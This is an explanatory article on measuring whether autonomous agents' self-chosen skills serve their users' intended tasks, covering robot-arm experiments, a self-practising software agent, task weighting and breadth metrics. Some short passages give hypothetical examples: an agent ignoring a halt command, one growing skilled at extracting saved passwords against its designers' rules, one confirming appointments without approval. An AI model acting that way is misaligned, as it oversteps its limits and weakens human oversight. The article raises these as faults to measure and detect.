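# Measuring how relevant an autonomous agent's learned skills are to its intended uses

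## Why an agent that chooses what to learn may learn the wrong things

An open-ended learner is an agent that keeps acquiring skills by setting its own goals, without a fixed list of tasks. The agent may be a robot, a character in a simulated world, or a language model (a program that produces text, and through text can operate a browser or a terminal). In most machine learning, an engineer picks a task and the system learns it. Engineers build open-ended learners for places such as homes, offices and workshops, where nobody can foresee everything that people will ask for. They hope that an agent that has practised freely will already know how to do what is asked, or something near it, but this depends on what it practised. The relevance of a learner's skills is the degree to which they serve the tasks people intend it for, and an agent can keep learning for a long time without its skills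 becoming more relevant.

### A robot arm and a software assistant

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) describes a simulated robot arm in the middle of a table, surrounded by two boxes and three cubes, one red, one green and one blue. The arm receives small colour pictures of the scene and moves by changing the angles of its joints. The simplest version of the experiment uses an existing learning system called LEXA and gives the arm no information about what the cubes are for. The arm explores, saves the pictures it takes, and then practises until it can recreate the scenes in some of them.

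Such a target is a goal, a state of the world that the agent tries to bring about. A skill is a reusable way of acting that produces some kind of result, such as pushing a cube across the table. Competence is how reliably the agent achieves a given goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The arm learns its skills by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent receives a numerical reward for what it does and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward.

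An agent with no task needs another source of reward. LEXA trains several predictors of what will happen when the arm moves, and rewards the exploring arm for reaching situations where the predictors disagree. They disagree where the arm has little experience, so the arm goes there. As it gains experience, the predictors come to agree, the reward disappears, and the arm moves on.

A learning signal of this sort is an intrinsic motivation. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) defines intrinsic motivations as whatever can push an agent to gain knowledge and skills when extrinsic motivations are missing. For a robot, extrinsic motivations track how far it has accomplished its user's goals. The typical intrinsic signal uses other parts of the agent's own controller to measure how much the agent knows or how fast it is improving. It doesn't measure anything about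 the user, so a red cube that nobody will ever mention can produce as much disagreement as a blue cube that somebody needs moved.

The software example is a language-model agent that runs on an ordinary computer. *GenericAgent* (2026) presents this agent, which comes from the Advantage AI Agent Lab, a joint laboratory with members from Fudan University and a company in Shenzhen. After completing a task, the agent can save the procedure as instructions or a script and reuse it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of such systems, also calls these stored procedures skills. The idea has spread quickly. Of the 124 papers in Li's review, two date from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

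What makes GenericAgent an open-ended learner is its behaviour when nobody is using it. A timer fires every six minutes by default, and an idle agent then plans some practice of its own. It scores each candidate task by a weighted sum in which every ingredient runs up to 10:

score = 0.3 × breadth + 0.2 × depth + 0.3 × utility + 0.2 × innovation

Breadth is high for categories in which the agent has few skills. Depth is high for skills it already uses a lot, which is some evidence of demand, although the usage counters also rise when the agent records its own practice. The agent's language model estimates utility (practical value) and innovation. Utility is the only direct judgement of whether the result will be useful, but it carries three tenths of the weight and is the agent's own estimate.

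The agent can end up practising a novelty of no practical value before it improves its most-used skill. Suppose, as a made-up example, that it has four skills per category on average. The novelty, in an empty category, might get breadth 10, depth 0, utility 1 and innovation 10, for a total of 5.3. The most-used skill has been used 20 times and is in a category of average size, so the published formulas give an improvement to it breadth 2 and depth 9.5. With utility 7 and innovation 2, its total is 5.0, and the agent practises the novelty first. The designers added a correction for bad guesses. If a task scored above 8 but the skill is used fewer than three times within 30 days, the agent cuts by a tenth the weight of the component that contributed most to the score. The novelty's score of 5.3 is too low to trigger this correction. The designers call the correction preliminary and do not yet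 have the long-term data to show that it works.

### What the word "open-ended" leaves out

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, proposed a core definition of open-ended learning because many papers used the term without one. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at every point in time, it will go on to produce something new to that observer. For a learner that works towards goals, the things produced are the goals. An agent that generates all of its goals itself is called autotelic.

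The definition of open-endedness is deliberately minimal. It includes novelty and an observer, but not usefulness. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's goal is to count to N, for ever larger N, and a naive observer would consider this open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues call such cases simplistic and suggest a more demanding observer, who accepts only goals that are substantially or interestingly new. That would rule out the counting agent, but it would not make the remaining agents useful. A robot arm that keeps inventing interesting cube towers is open-ended to any observer who finds towers interesting, even if that observer wanted the arm to clear the table.

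The definition also assumes an infinite future, though Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that real agents have finite lives. This matters because a learner that keeps widening its range of skills might eventually learn the useful ones if it had unlimited time, but might not learn them within a week.

### Limited time and the autonomy-alignment problem

Cartoni and colleagues build their argument on that limit. Because exploration time is short, an unfocused robot tends to end up with shallow skill over all the tasks it discovers, including those that are irrelevant to its users. The objective they had earlier proposed for such robots has the same lack of focus. It is to find the controller settings θ that maximise

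E [ R(g) ], with g drawn from τ

where R(g) is the total reward that measures performance on goal g, E is the average over goals, and τ is the distribution of all possible goals in the environment. No user draws goals from τ. People draw theirs from a much narrower set in which a few tasks come up daily and most never do. The name for that set, with a weight on each task for how often it arises or how much it matters, is the intended-use distribution.

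Suppose a robot can learn ten tasks, of which its user needs two, and we measure its competence at each task by how often it succeeds. A generalist robot reaches a competence of 0.3 on all ten. A specialist reaches 0.9 on the two tasks the user needs and 0.15 on each of the other eight. Both robots average 0.3 over the ten tasks, but the specialist succeeds three times as often on the tasks the user needs.

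Roboticists in the same circle have named the wider difficulty the autonomy-alignment problem. The problem is how to let a robot learn by itself while ensuring that it learns knowledge and behaviour that serve people's practical aims and fit their broader values, such as safety. Their framework starts from a purpose, which is what designers or users want the robot to learn, do or avoid, stated independently of any particular environment. For example, "keep the toys tidy" is a purpose, and getting a certain brick into the box by the door is a goal that serves it in one room.

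The framework divides the problem into four parts:

1. Aligning the robot's purposes with the human ones. A user who says "toys" may get a robot that has understood "small coloured things".
2. Weighing purposes against each other. In one imagined scenario a robot has to visit a person during the day and also keep its battery charged. With priorities of 10 and 2 it spends the day visiting and risks running flat, and at night it passes close to a sleeping human. The user lowers the 10 to 5 and adds a penalty for approaching people at night, and the robot then does both jobs.
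3. Turning purposes into concrete goals. The robot has to work out which objects in this room are toys, and what arrangement of them would count as tidy.
4. Acquiring competence, so that the robot achieves those goals reliably.

The framework adds formal conditions for when a robot has fulfilled a purpose. The parts can fail separately, which matters for measurement. A robot with the wrong idea of what a toy is can still keep getting better at its goals, and its learning curves will look excellent.

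The European Union has funded research on this problem. According to CORDIS, its database of funded research, the PILLAR-Robots project aims to get autonomous robots to learn skills relevant to real applications in agriculture and food, educational entertainment, and industry and retail. Cartoni's arm came out of that project.

There is still a reasonable case for letting an agent choose freely what to learn. Baldassarre points out that the value of intrinsic motivations is hard to measure because it appears only later, when the agent uses what it learned to reach somebody's goals. A skill that looks useless during exploration may be what a user wants six months later. *GenericAgent* similarly argues that users' instructions are sparse and concern whatever is urgent, so an agent that learned only from them would never develop most of the skills it could. Cartoni and colleagues partly address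 this by giving the arm a purpose that names a class of tasks, such as manipulating blue objects, and letting it choose for itself within that class. This seems a sensible compromise when users can name the class. When they cannot, learning a wide range of skills helps prepare the agent for later requests, but it is worth measuring how much of that learning goes unused.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

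In one small experiment, an agent did better on capability and following instructions than on whether its abilities were the ones people wanted. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) gave a language model, Qwen3-4B, some file tools, a long-term memory and the ability to set its own tasks. The agent solved the tasks it set itself very well. It also followed detailed, step-by-step instructions well, but often failed when instructions were vague.

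Then the experimenters left the agent unsupervised for a number of runs. It built a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several checkers for perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to its training data, where such exercises are common. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted on the next run but then lost the advice because it hadn't saved it. These are qualitative observations of a small model. A stronger one might well choose less common exercises, but it would still need some source of information about what its user wants.

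Relevance is the middle question, and evidence about the other two does not answer it. People are most often tempted to judge relevance by the number of skills an agent has stored. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents work through sequences of 100 tasks in fields such as law and finance, saving skills as they went. GPT-4o, the weaker model, stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, so ranking the two by number of skills would have put the weaker model first. Counting how often skills are reused is better but still unreliable, since Li cites a benchmark in which agents used their stored skills a great deal but gained little from them.

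An agent can be obedient without having learned relevant skills. An arm that has only practised with the red cube may halt on command, but it is no help with the blue one. An arm with exactly the right skills could also ignore the command to halt, which is a serious fault that a test of relevance will not detect.

### Purposeless growth, misdirected growth and instrumental skills

An agent's skills can drift away from its intended uses in two ways. Purposeless growth is a gain in skills that serve no intended use, directly or as a step towards one. The fourth or fifth number checker is an example, unless the user teaches number theory. Misdirected growth is a gain in skills that the designers or users don't want the agent to have or use. GenericAgent's designers forbid it to touch system secrets or its core source code while it explores. If such an agent still got steadily better at extracting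 saved passwords, its growth would be misdirected.

Purposeless growth and misdirected growth need different measures. Purposeless growth uses up practice time and clutters the store of skills, so the amount matters, and an average is enough to measure it. Even one misdirected skill may be too many, and an average over hundreds of harmless skills would hide it.

Some skills seem purposeless but are instrumental, meaning that an intended task needs them even though nobody wants them for their own sake. A robot arm, for example, has to get close to a cube before it can put the cube in a box, so the purpose-directed version of Cartoni's arm earns a reward for bringing its gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object. Similarly, a household robot may have to learn to open doors.

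Instrumental skills, which help an agent do other tasks, are hard to classify as relevant or wasted. An assessor who only compares the agent's skills with a list of intended tasks will count hovering as waste. But counting every skill that might help with something as relevant would leave no waste at all, since even a palindrome checker contains a loop that could be reused. A more workable test is whether the agent does worse on some intended task without the skill.

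All of these labels depend on what people want from the agent, so assessors first have to state the intended uses and give them weights. Next, they need to list what the agent has learned, including the skills nobody wanted, and score that list against the uses. They then need to check the score against tests on tasks the agent has not met before, some of them with distracting or dangerous objects within reach. If the agent keeps its skills as text or code, an auditor can read them and measure what each one adds. An open-ended learner keeps learning after the assessment, so somebody has to go on monitoring it, because the score may no longer hold a few months later.

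## Stating the intended uses as weighted tasks

Suppose a robot arm in a fruit-packing shed has practised by itself and can now stack crates, roll apples and crush peaches. Crushing peaches is a fault if the shed sells whole fruit, but it may be the arm's most valuable skill if the shed makes juice. An assessor cannot tell which it is by watching the arm, because the answer depends on the owner's plans. The assessor therefore needs the intended uses in writing, preferably before seeing what the arm has learned, because anyone who sees the skills first can think up a use for almost all of them.

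Roboticists developed the purpose framework for the autonomy-alignment problem. It provides a way to write down the outcomes the owner wants and wants to avoid, but is much less helpful for deciding how much weight each use should have.

### From a purpose to goals in one shed

The shed's state at any moment includes the position of every fruit, crate and arm joint. The owner observes part of that state and cares about only a few features of it. An encoding space, E, is the set of values those features can take. For this owner, the dimensions of E might be the share of fruit in a crate with its own kind and the number of bruised fruit. Neither is specific to one shed, so the same E would also suit a shed that handles different fruit.

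Next, a utility function U gives every point in the encoding space a number. The owner might choose +1 for fully sorted fruit with no bruises, −1 for any outcome with bruised fruit, and 0 for everything else. The purpose P is the set of points whose utility is not zero:

P = { e in E : U(e) ≠ 0 }

With negative utilities, the owner can list the outcomes to avoid alongside the outcomes to produce. The sign of the utility also helps to classify the arm's skills later. Apart from instrumental skills, those with zero utility count as purposeless growth and those with negative utility as misdirected growth. If the owner forgets to list bruising, its utility is in effect zero, so learning to squeeze peaches will look purposeless at worst, rather than misdirected.

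The last step turns the purpose into goals for a given environment. In a particular shed, the goal is the set of all observations that fall inside P once the owner has reduced them to the features that matter. Each observation has the same utility as the point it reduces to. The purpose can stay the same while the number of ways to finish the job changes. A shed with apples, peaches and pears and three crates, one for each kind, has six ways, while a shed with two kinds and two crates has two.

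The robot has its own camera and encoding of what it sees, so it goes through the same steps separately. Under the framework, the robot and owner are aligned on a purpose when both sets of steps lead to the same physical states. A robot that encodes fruit by colour might put red apples in with ripe peaches and record a perfect result. Assessors should therefore write goals in terms of where each fruit ends up, and ignore the robot's internal labels.

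The owner can program the utilities directly, describe them in words, or approve examples of well-packed crates. Words are ambiguous, and a handful of approved crates may not show how soft a peach has to be before it counts as bruised. If the robot has several purposes, it multiplies each purpose's utility by its priority and adds the results. The priorities set how much each purpose counts, and the utilities rank the outcomes within each one.

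### One satisfying goal or all of them

The framework has two conditions for fulfilling a purpose. Write G for the wanted goal states, C(s) for the robot's competence at reaching state s, and c for a threshold:

- One-goal condition: C(s) > c for at least one s in G.
- Every-goal condition: C(s) > c for every s in G.

The one-goal condition suits an owner who wants the fruit sorted and doesn't care which kind goes in which crate. The every-goal condition suits an owner who decides each morning which crate goes to which customer. The second case is typical of open-ended learning, where the robot practises first and the user names a specific goal later.

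Suppose the arm reaches one of the six arrangements with a competence of 0.95 and each of the others with 0.4, and the threshold is 0.9. The arm passes the one-goal condition but fails the every-goal condition. An assessor who reports only that the arm "fulfils the purpose" could badly mislead the second owner. The framework also has a graded version of the every-goal condition, the average competence over all the wanted goals, which is 0.49 here.

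Both conditions have gaps that an assessor needs to fill. The framework assumes, for simplicity, that every point in the purpose is equally good. But a purpose can also contain points with negative utility, and G has to leave these out, or an arm that reliably bruises fruit would pass the one-goal condition. The outcomes to avoid need a separate limit, such as a maximum number of bruised fruit per thousand. The one-goal condition also establishes only that the arm can reach a good state, and an arm that can sort fruit may still spend the day stacking crates. An arm fails the every-goal condition if even one arrangement is physically out of reach, and in that case the average is more informative.

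### Average performance over the intended tasks

An average over six arrangements treats them as equally likely. If one customer orders every day and another once a year, the assessor needs weights, and the neighbouring field of zero-shot reinforcement learning already has the formula. In that field, an agent first practises without any task. Somebody then describes a task as a reward function, which gives a number to every state, and the agent must act on it without further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the set of reward functions to be either all possible ones or only the tasks of interest. The test tasks come from a distribution that the agent doesn't know while it trains.

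Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, writes the expected performance of such an agent as

E [ V(r, π, s₀) ], with r drawn from β and s₀ drawn from ρ₀

Here r is the reward function for one task and β is the distribution of test tasks. The agent condenses r into a short list of numbers, z, and follows π, the rule for choosing actions (policy) that it prepared for that z. The value V is the total reward it collects from the starting state s₀, with later rewards counting for less. Starting states are drawn from the distribution ρ₀. For a finite list of tasks, the formula is a weighted sum of the agent's average value on each task.

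The robot objective that averages competence over all possible goals has the same form. It measures relevance when β is the intended-use distribution.

The owner can mistakenly count importance twice, once in the rewards and once in the weights. If the owner doubles all the rewards for peach tasks, V doubles on those tasks for any given policy, which changes the total exactly as doubling the weight on peaches would. It is safer to scale every task's value to the same range, such as 0 to 1, and express importance only through the weights.

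### What to assume when the tasks are unknown

Often nobody knows β in advance. Ollivier proposes choosing a prior, an assumed distribution of tasks, and training the agent to maximise the formula under it. Ollivier works out how to do this for several priors designed to contain as little information about the tasks as possible.

The white-noise prior makes the reward at each state independent of the reward at every other state. A reward function r has a probability density proportional to

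exp( −½ × average of r(s)² )

where the average is over the states in the robot's recorded experience. Under this prior, a peach in the left crate might earn a large reward while the same peach a centimetre to the side costs just as much.

The smooth prior, which Ollivier calls the Dirichlet prior, makes that sort of jump unlikely. It replaces the average in the formula with

average of (r(s) − r(s′))² + α × average of r(s)²

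where s′ is the state that came straight after s in the recordings and α is a positive constant. States that follow one another then tend to have similar rewards.

The sparse-goal prior picks one recorded state at random and puts all the reward there. An extended version picks several states and gives each a random weight, positive or negative. With suitable scaling, the extended version approaches white noise as the number of chosen states grows.

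Some existing methods have a built-in prior that nobody chose. Successor features, for example, prepare policies for many rewards at once. The robot learns features φ(s), numbers that describe a state, such as how many peaches are in the left crate. It then practises for many rewards of the form φ(s)·z, where z weights each feature. At test time, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method needs the reward at only a small number of states. It finds z by linear regression and runs the policy for that z.

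Many different tasks can produce the same z, and all of them then get the same policy. Because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, the best shared policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward of those tasks. Successor features instead use the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward φ(s)·z. Ollivier proves that the two policies are the same under the white-noise prior, because the part of the reward that the features can't express is then independent of the part they can, and averages to zero. Under the sparse-goal prior, the two policies generally differ.

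If the arm's features count the fruit in each crate but leave out bruising, using successor features amounts to assuming that, for given crate counts, the owner is as likely to like bruises as to dislike them. A fruit seller would reject this assumption, but it is easy to miss because it isn't written in the code.

A prior chosen without considering the intended uses still favors some uses over others. Under a white-noise prior, the reward changes when two identical apples swap places, though an owner who wants sorted fruit doesn't care which apple is which. The sparse-goal prior draws goals from recorded states, so a robot arm that spent the week stacking crates will mostly get goals about stacks.

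Ollivier also shows that these priors can produce oddly narrow skills. Suppose a robot has only one feature, can reach any state and stay there, and weights later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Under the white-noise prior, its best strategy is to compare the reward at two particular states and go to the better one. The result is the same under the smooth prior, except that the two states tend to be far apart. The arm in the shed would learn two arrangements of the fruit and make whichever the owner prefers. Because this behaviour is optimal for the prior, Ollivier suggests that the prior doesn't match the tasks people set. One remedy is to mix several priors, which is simple because the formula is linear in β and training can alternate between them, though Ollivier considers it unclear how much this helps. Another is to penalise variation in performance across tasks.

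Experiments confirm that the choice can matter a good deal. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) trained simulated walking bodies with successor features and a related method. Standard practice is to draw z uniformly from all directions, but when there are many features, most directions are almost unrelated to any movement the body can make. Good and bad policies then earn nearly the same reward, so the learner can't tell them apart. Bendib and colleagues prove that the average variance in return between policies is the total spread of achievable behaviour divided by the number of features, so it shrinks towards zero as features are added.

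Their alternative method cuts recorded movements into short stretches, finds the z that would reward each stretch most, and draws training tasks from a distribution fitted to those z values. It did better than uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two, with an average gain of 20%. Mixing uniformly sampled tasks back in mostly made performance worse, so adding a generic prior to a more informative one can reduce performance.

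The test tasks were movements such as walking, running and flipping. The gain shows that recorded behaviour is a better guide than random directions to physically sensible tasks, but what a body can do is only loosely related to what its users need. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underrepresent behaviours that are feasible but rare in the recordings. If an arm had hardly ever lifted a grape, the method would generate few tasks involving grapes, even if customers often ordered them.

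### Where the weights come from

Logs of actual use have a similar bias. They are easy to collect and record real requests, but people stop asking for tasks the agent does badly. If the arm drops grapes, the workers pack them by hand. The log then contains no requests to pack grapes, so the task gets a weight of zero and the missing skill doesn't affect the score.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) chose 45 tasks for a survey about software agents, reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Most recorded use of generative AI is writing, practical guidance and looking things up. Records of conversations don't yet include actions such as booking travel or managing subscriptions, so the researchers took those from demonstrations of agents. They also added medical and mental-health tasks, which are underrepresented in current use but central to public concern.

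The survey covered 289 US adults who had used AI before. People who had already used it for a task wanted somewhat more of that task automated, even after adjustment for trust and other factors. The survey can't establish whether the use or the wish for automation came first. But if using AI creates the demand, weights based on usage logs will keep favouring whatever the earliest agents could do.

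Counting how often each task arises, including when people do it themselves, solves part of the problem because it covers the grapes packed by hand. But frequency is a poor guide to importance. The arm may place thousands of apples for every mouldy one it has to remove, yet one mouldy apple can spoil a crate. Assessors without counts sometimes weight every task equally, which makes the result depend on how they divide the work into tasks. If they split "sort apples" into five tasks, one for each variety, sorting apples counts five times as much.

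Economic value can correct for importance, but it may produce a very different ranking from what people want automated. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much of each task they would want an AI to do, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it, and what they would pay once for an automated version. In these four of the nine areas they covered, the two answers often pointed in different directions:

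| Area | Average automation wanted (0 to 4) | Median one-time payment |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Workplace and professional support | 1.96 | $15 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | $5 |

Travel had the highest average preference for automation but tied for the lowest payment. Workplace support ranked sixth of the nine for automation and first for payment. A designer would therefore build a travel agent if the weights came from preference, but an office assistant if they came from payment.

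Mean payments are also sensitive to extreme answers. The median one-time payment over all tasks was $10, but a single answer of $200,000 adds about $82 to the mean of the 2,429 usable answers. Stated payments are hypothetical and partly reflect how much money people have. Wages and other labour-market figures can supply weights too, but they leave out unpaid work.

Weighting tasks by how serious a failure would be accounts for rare tasks where mistakes do great damage, but it requires estimates of accidents that may never have happened. It can also confuse how important it is that the agent does a task well with whether people want the agent to do it at all. In the survey, 32% of answers about mental health and emotional support asked for no automation. Giving such tasks a large weight would reward an agent for learning to do something that many people don't want it to do.

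People often want to hand over only part of a risky task. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The intended use is proposing appointments, and confirming one without approval should have a negative utility. Weights may be unsuitable for the worst outcomes, because in a weighted sum enough correctly sorted apples can offset an injured hand. The purpose framework instead allows a strict hierarchy, in which the robot has to satisfy safety purposes before any others count.

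Before an agent has users, the designers' own judgement is sometimes the only basis for the weights. Such judgements depend on how the question is asked. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used two language models to rate how far people could delegate various work tasks to AI agents. In a pilot, telling a model that it was itself an agent raised the average rating from 1.33 to 1.64 for the same tasks. The models' ratings may also favour software, which they know well, and reflect gaps in their training data about work outside rich countries. A human check on 300 tasks was of limited help, because one of the paper's authors led it and nobody recorded which rater gave which score, so nobody can measure how much the raters disagreed. The index measures how far tasks can be delegated, not how much they matter, but a panel of designers assigning weights could go wrong in the same ways. They should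 at least record the exact question and each person's answers.

### Keeping several weightings

Since each source misleads in its own way, it is better to record several plausible weightings than to settle on one. For the packing shed they might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Task | By logged requests | By sales value | By cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort apples | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
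| Sort peaches | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pack grapes | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Remove mouldy fruit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Comparing the weights across each row shows where the owner needs to think harder. The weight on peaches hardly changes, so it needs little debate, but the weight on mouldy fruit ranges from 0.05 to 0.60 and the weight on apples from 0.10 to 0.70. Averaging the columns would hide these differences. The zero for grapes needs an explanation next to it, because it could mean either that nobody wants this task done or that the arm can't do it yet.

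Keeping several columns requires very little extra testing. Because the expected-performance formula is linear in the weights, the assessor can measure the arm's value on each task once and apply every weighting afterwards. If one arm beats another under every weighting, the disagreement about weights doesn't affect the choice. If the order changes, the owner has to decide which uses matter more, and more testing on the same tasks won't settle that.

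The owner may also want to reserve perhaps a tenth of the weight for requests nobody has thought of. A mixture of Ollivier's priors could generate tasks for that share, although tasks invented by a few outsiders would probably be closer to what customers ask for. Each weighting should carry a date and a source, since a single new customer can make it out of date. Assessors should fix the weightings before they see any results, because with enough weightings to choose from, an arm that does only one thing well can come first under at least one of them.

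## Listing what the agent has learned, and what measures of breadth show

Once the owner of the packing shed has fixed the weights, the assessor needs to find out what the arm can do. Nobody chose its skills, so there is no list of them. After free practice, such an agent is often a single policy with an extra input, z, that selects the skill. Depending on the method, z may be a whole number, a direction in an abstract space or a picture of a goal. The assessor generally has to try a value of z to find out what it does.

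### Taking an inventory

An inventory takes four steps:

1. Sample values of z, normally from the distribution the agent practised with.
2. Run the policy with each value for a fixed number of steps, from a known starting state.
3. Record where the run ends, the path it took and anything else it changed.
4. Group runs with similar results, so that each group becomes one entry in the list.

In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on two simulated four-legged robots. They sampled 48 values of z uniformly, ran each for a fixed number of steps and pooled the positions the robots visited. Their learning method exploits symmetry, so rotating the z for walking north by 90 degrees gives a skill for walking east. They compared it with an older method from *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023), which often produced clusters of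 skills that differed only slightly in direction. A list of 48 such runs contains far fewer than 48 different skills, so the grouping step matters.

Grouping requires a measure of how far apart two results are. Distance in centimetres is a poor choice if there is a partition between two crates, because the arm may need many steps to get from one side to the other. Park, Rybkin and Levine instead use the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. But this measure would still put a gentle grip and a bruising grip close together, since the arm can go from one to the other by squeezing slightly harder. The assessor should therefore also record the features the owner cares about, such as the number of bruised fruit, and put runs in separate groups if those features differ.

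Sampling can easily miss a rare skill. If a skill takes up 1% of the distribution of z, the probability that 48 independent samples all miss it is 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62%. Finding it with 95% probability takes 299 samples. Missing such a skill hardly affects an estimate of average breadth, but an assessor looking for misdirected growth may need hundreds of samples, and should also search deliberately for the values of z that do the most damage.

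An inventory from a single starting point can also mislead. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, moved a simulated robot's starting position and found that the same z no longer produced the same path. The policy depended on the robot's absolute position because the robot had always started from the same place in training. They also froze the skills that robots had learned with METRA and trained a second controller to choose among them to reach random goals. From a fixed start, a humanoid robot succeeded 52% of the time and a four-legged one 81%. From random starts, each succeeded only 4% of the time. The same z can also produce a different movement as training continues, so each inventory applies only to one saved version of the agent.

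Running skills one at a time doesn't show what the agent can do by combining them. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) measures this by running every possible chain of skills of a given length from one starting state and computing the fraction of states in which at least one chain ends. This is practical for small sets of skills, but ten skills already make 10,000 chains of length four. The paper's learning method is designed to produce skills that each change one variable, such as the position of one object, with few side effects. Side effects belong in the inventory too, because an arm that knocks over a crate while delivering a peach has done something different from one that only delivers the peach.

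### Four measures of breadth

Researchers usually condense all these runs into one number for how much the agent has learned to do. One common measure is state coverage, which divides the space into a grid and computes

coverage = cells visited / cells in the region

Measured coverage depends on which region is counted. For one of their robots, Chang and colleagues counted only cells in a square from −30 to 30 in each direction. They matched the square to the farthest the robot could get in the later test tasks, to avoid "counting irrelevant areas". The choice is reasonable, but it is a judgement of relevance, and a reader who sees only a graph labelled "coverage" would take the graph for a neutral measure of exploration.

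The choice of region can determine which robot ranks first. Suppose the cells are one unit wide, so the square contains 3,600 cells. One robot visits 900 cells, all inside the square, and another visits 1,800, of which 600 are inside. The first robot covers 25% of the square and the second covers 17%. Park, Oh and colleagues also ran 48 sampled skills, but counted the distinct cells visited without dividing by the size of a region. By that count the second robot would rank first, with twice as many cells as the other.

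Coverage gives a cell the same credit whether the agent passed through once or spends all day there. The entropy of the visited states accounts for the difference:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. If an arm divides its time equally among four crates, the entropy is 2 bits. If it spends 97% of its time at one crate and 1% at each of the others, it still covers all four, but the entropy is only 0.24 bits. High entropy means that the arm spreads its time evenly, which is a strange thing to want if nine tenths of the orders are for apples.

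Mutual information measures how much the choice of skill affects where the agent goes:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill is running, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer has seen the state. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) uses the difference, H(Z) − H(Z | S), as a training objective. It rewards the agent when an observer can infer the skill from the states it visits, and also trains each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

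If the agent has eight equally likely skills and an observer can always tell them apart, the mutual information is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. An arm can score 3 bits by putting fruit into eight different crates or by holding its gripper still at eight heights a millimetre apart. Park, Rybkin and Levine point out that this is why agents trained on mutual information often learn simple, static behaviours. Their method uses a related quantity that also grows with the distance between skills, measured in steps, which rewards the agent for making its skills go far apart.

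The last measure is the number of distinct goals the agent can reach, meaning goals g for which its competence C(g) exceeds a threshold c. It is the easiest measure to explain to an owner, but somebody has to list the goals and decide which ones count as distinct. For example, an arm's ability to stack 2, 3, 4 and 5 crates could count as reaching one goal or four.

### Broad skills that are no use

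A robot can score well on breadth with a very narrow range of skills. *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* gives the example of a four-legged robot that covers a wide area by rolling in different directions, although rolling is all it has learned. Conversely, Park, Rybkin and Levine warn that an agent that seeks new states may keep finding new combinations of joint angles without ever exploring the room. Whether either robot scores well on breadth depends on if the grid divides up floor positions or joint angles.

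Rewarding distance has a drawback for work like fruit packing. Park, Oh and colleagues, whose method builds on METRA, acknowledge that such objectives encourage large movements and hinder learning the small, precise ones needed to handle objects. An arm trained this way might learn to swing across the whole shed without learning to grip fruit gently.

The same researchers' full method includes a component that keeps information about absolute position out of the policy. Without this component, a robot still achieved high state coverage in free practice but struggled to reach goals from random starting positions. The researchers conclude that high coverage is necessary but not sufficient for skills that will serve as a general foundation. High coverage may not be necessary for a known and limited set of uses. An arm can do the shed's four tasks well without visiting most of the positions it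 could reach.

### The experimenter's idea of what is relevant

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) explain why such agents are hard to evaluate. In ordinary reinforcement learning the experimenter knows the goals in advance and can measure success on each. An agent that invents its goals may have more possible behaviours than the experimenter could ever examine. Colas and colleagues would ideally have people interact with the trained agent, set it goals and look for what it is good at. Because researchers also need measurements they can compare, the survey lists five kinds of indirect evidence:

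- Exploration: entropy or coverage of the visited states, or the number of interactions reached from a list that the experimenter finds interesting.
- Generalisation: success on goals that the experimenter kept out of training.
- Transfer: how well and how quickly the agent learns tasks that somebody sets it afterwards, which is what benchmarks such as URLB test.
- Internal inspection: how the agent represents its goals, and in what order it learned them.
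- Robustness: performance in environments that are very large, change over time or contain distractions and impossible tasks.

Entropy and coverage can be calculated without knowing what users want, although someone still has to choose the states and the grid. Generalisation tests need more judgement because the experimenter selects a set of relevant goals to hold out. Colas and colleagues warn that the result is "biased towards what the experimenter assesses as relevant goals". This bias is a drawback for researchers who want to compare learning methods in general. Someone assessing relevance, however, needs a test that favours some goals over others, provided that the preference belongs to the users and is written down. If the experimenter holds out goals about neat stacks because stacks are easy to score, the result is little evidence of how well the agent can pack peaches.

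Colas and colleagues also caution against treating success on later tasks as the objective of free learning, because children don't acquire skills with a specific future task in mind. That is a fair point about how to design a learner, but the owner of a fruit-packing arm will still want to know how well its skills suit that job.

### What maximising mutual information leaves out

An agent that learns skills by maximising mutual information is not guaranteed to learn the useful ones, even if it learns many distinct skills. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves this geometrically, and an agent with only three states is enough to show it.

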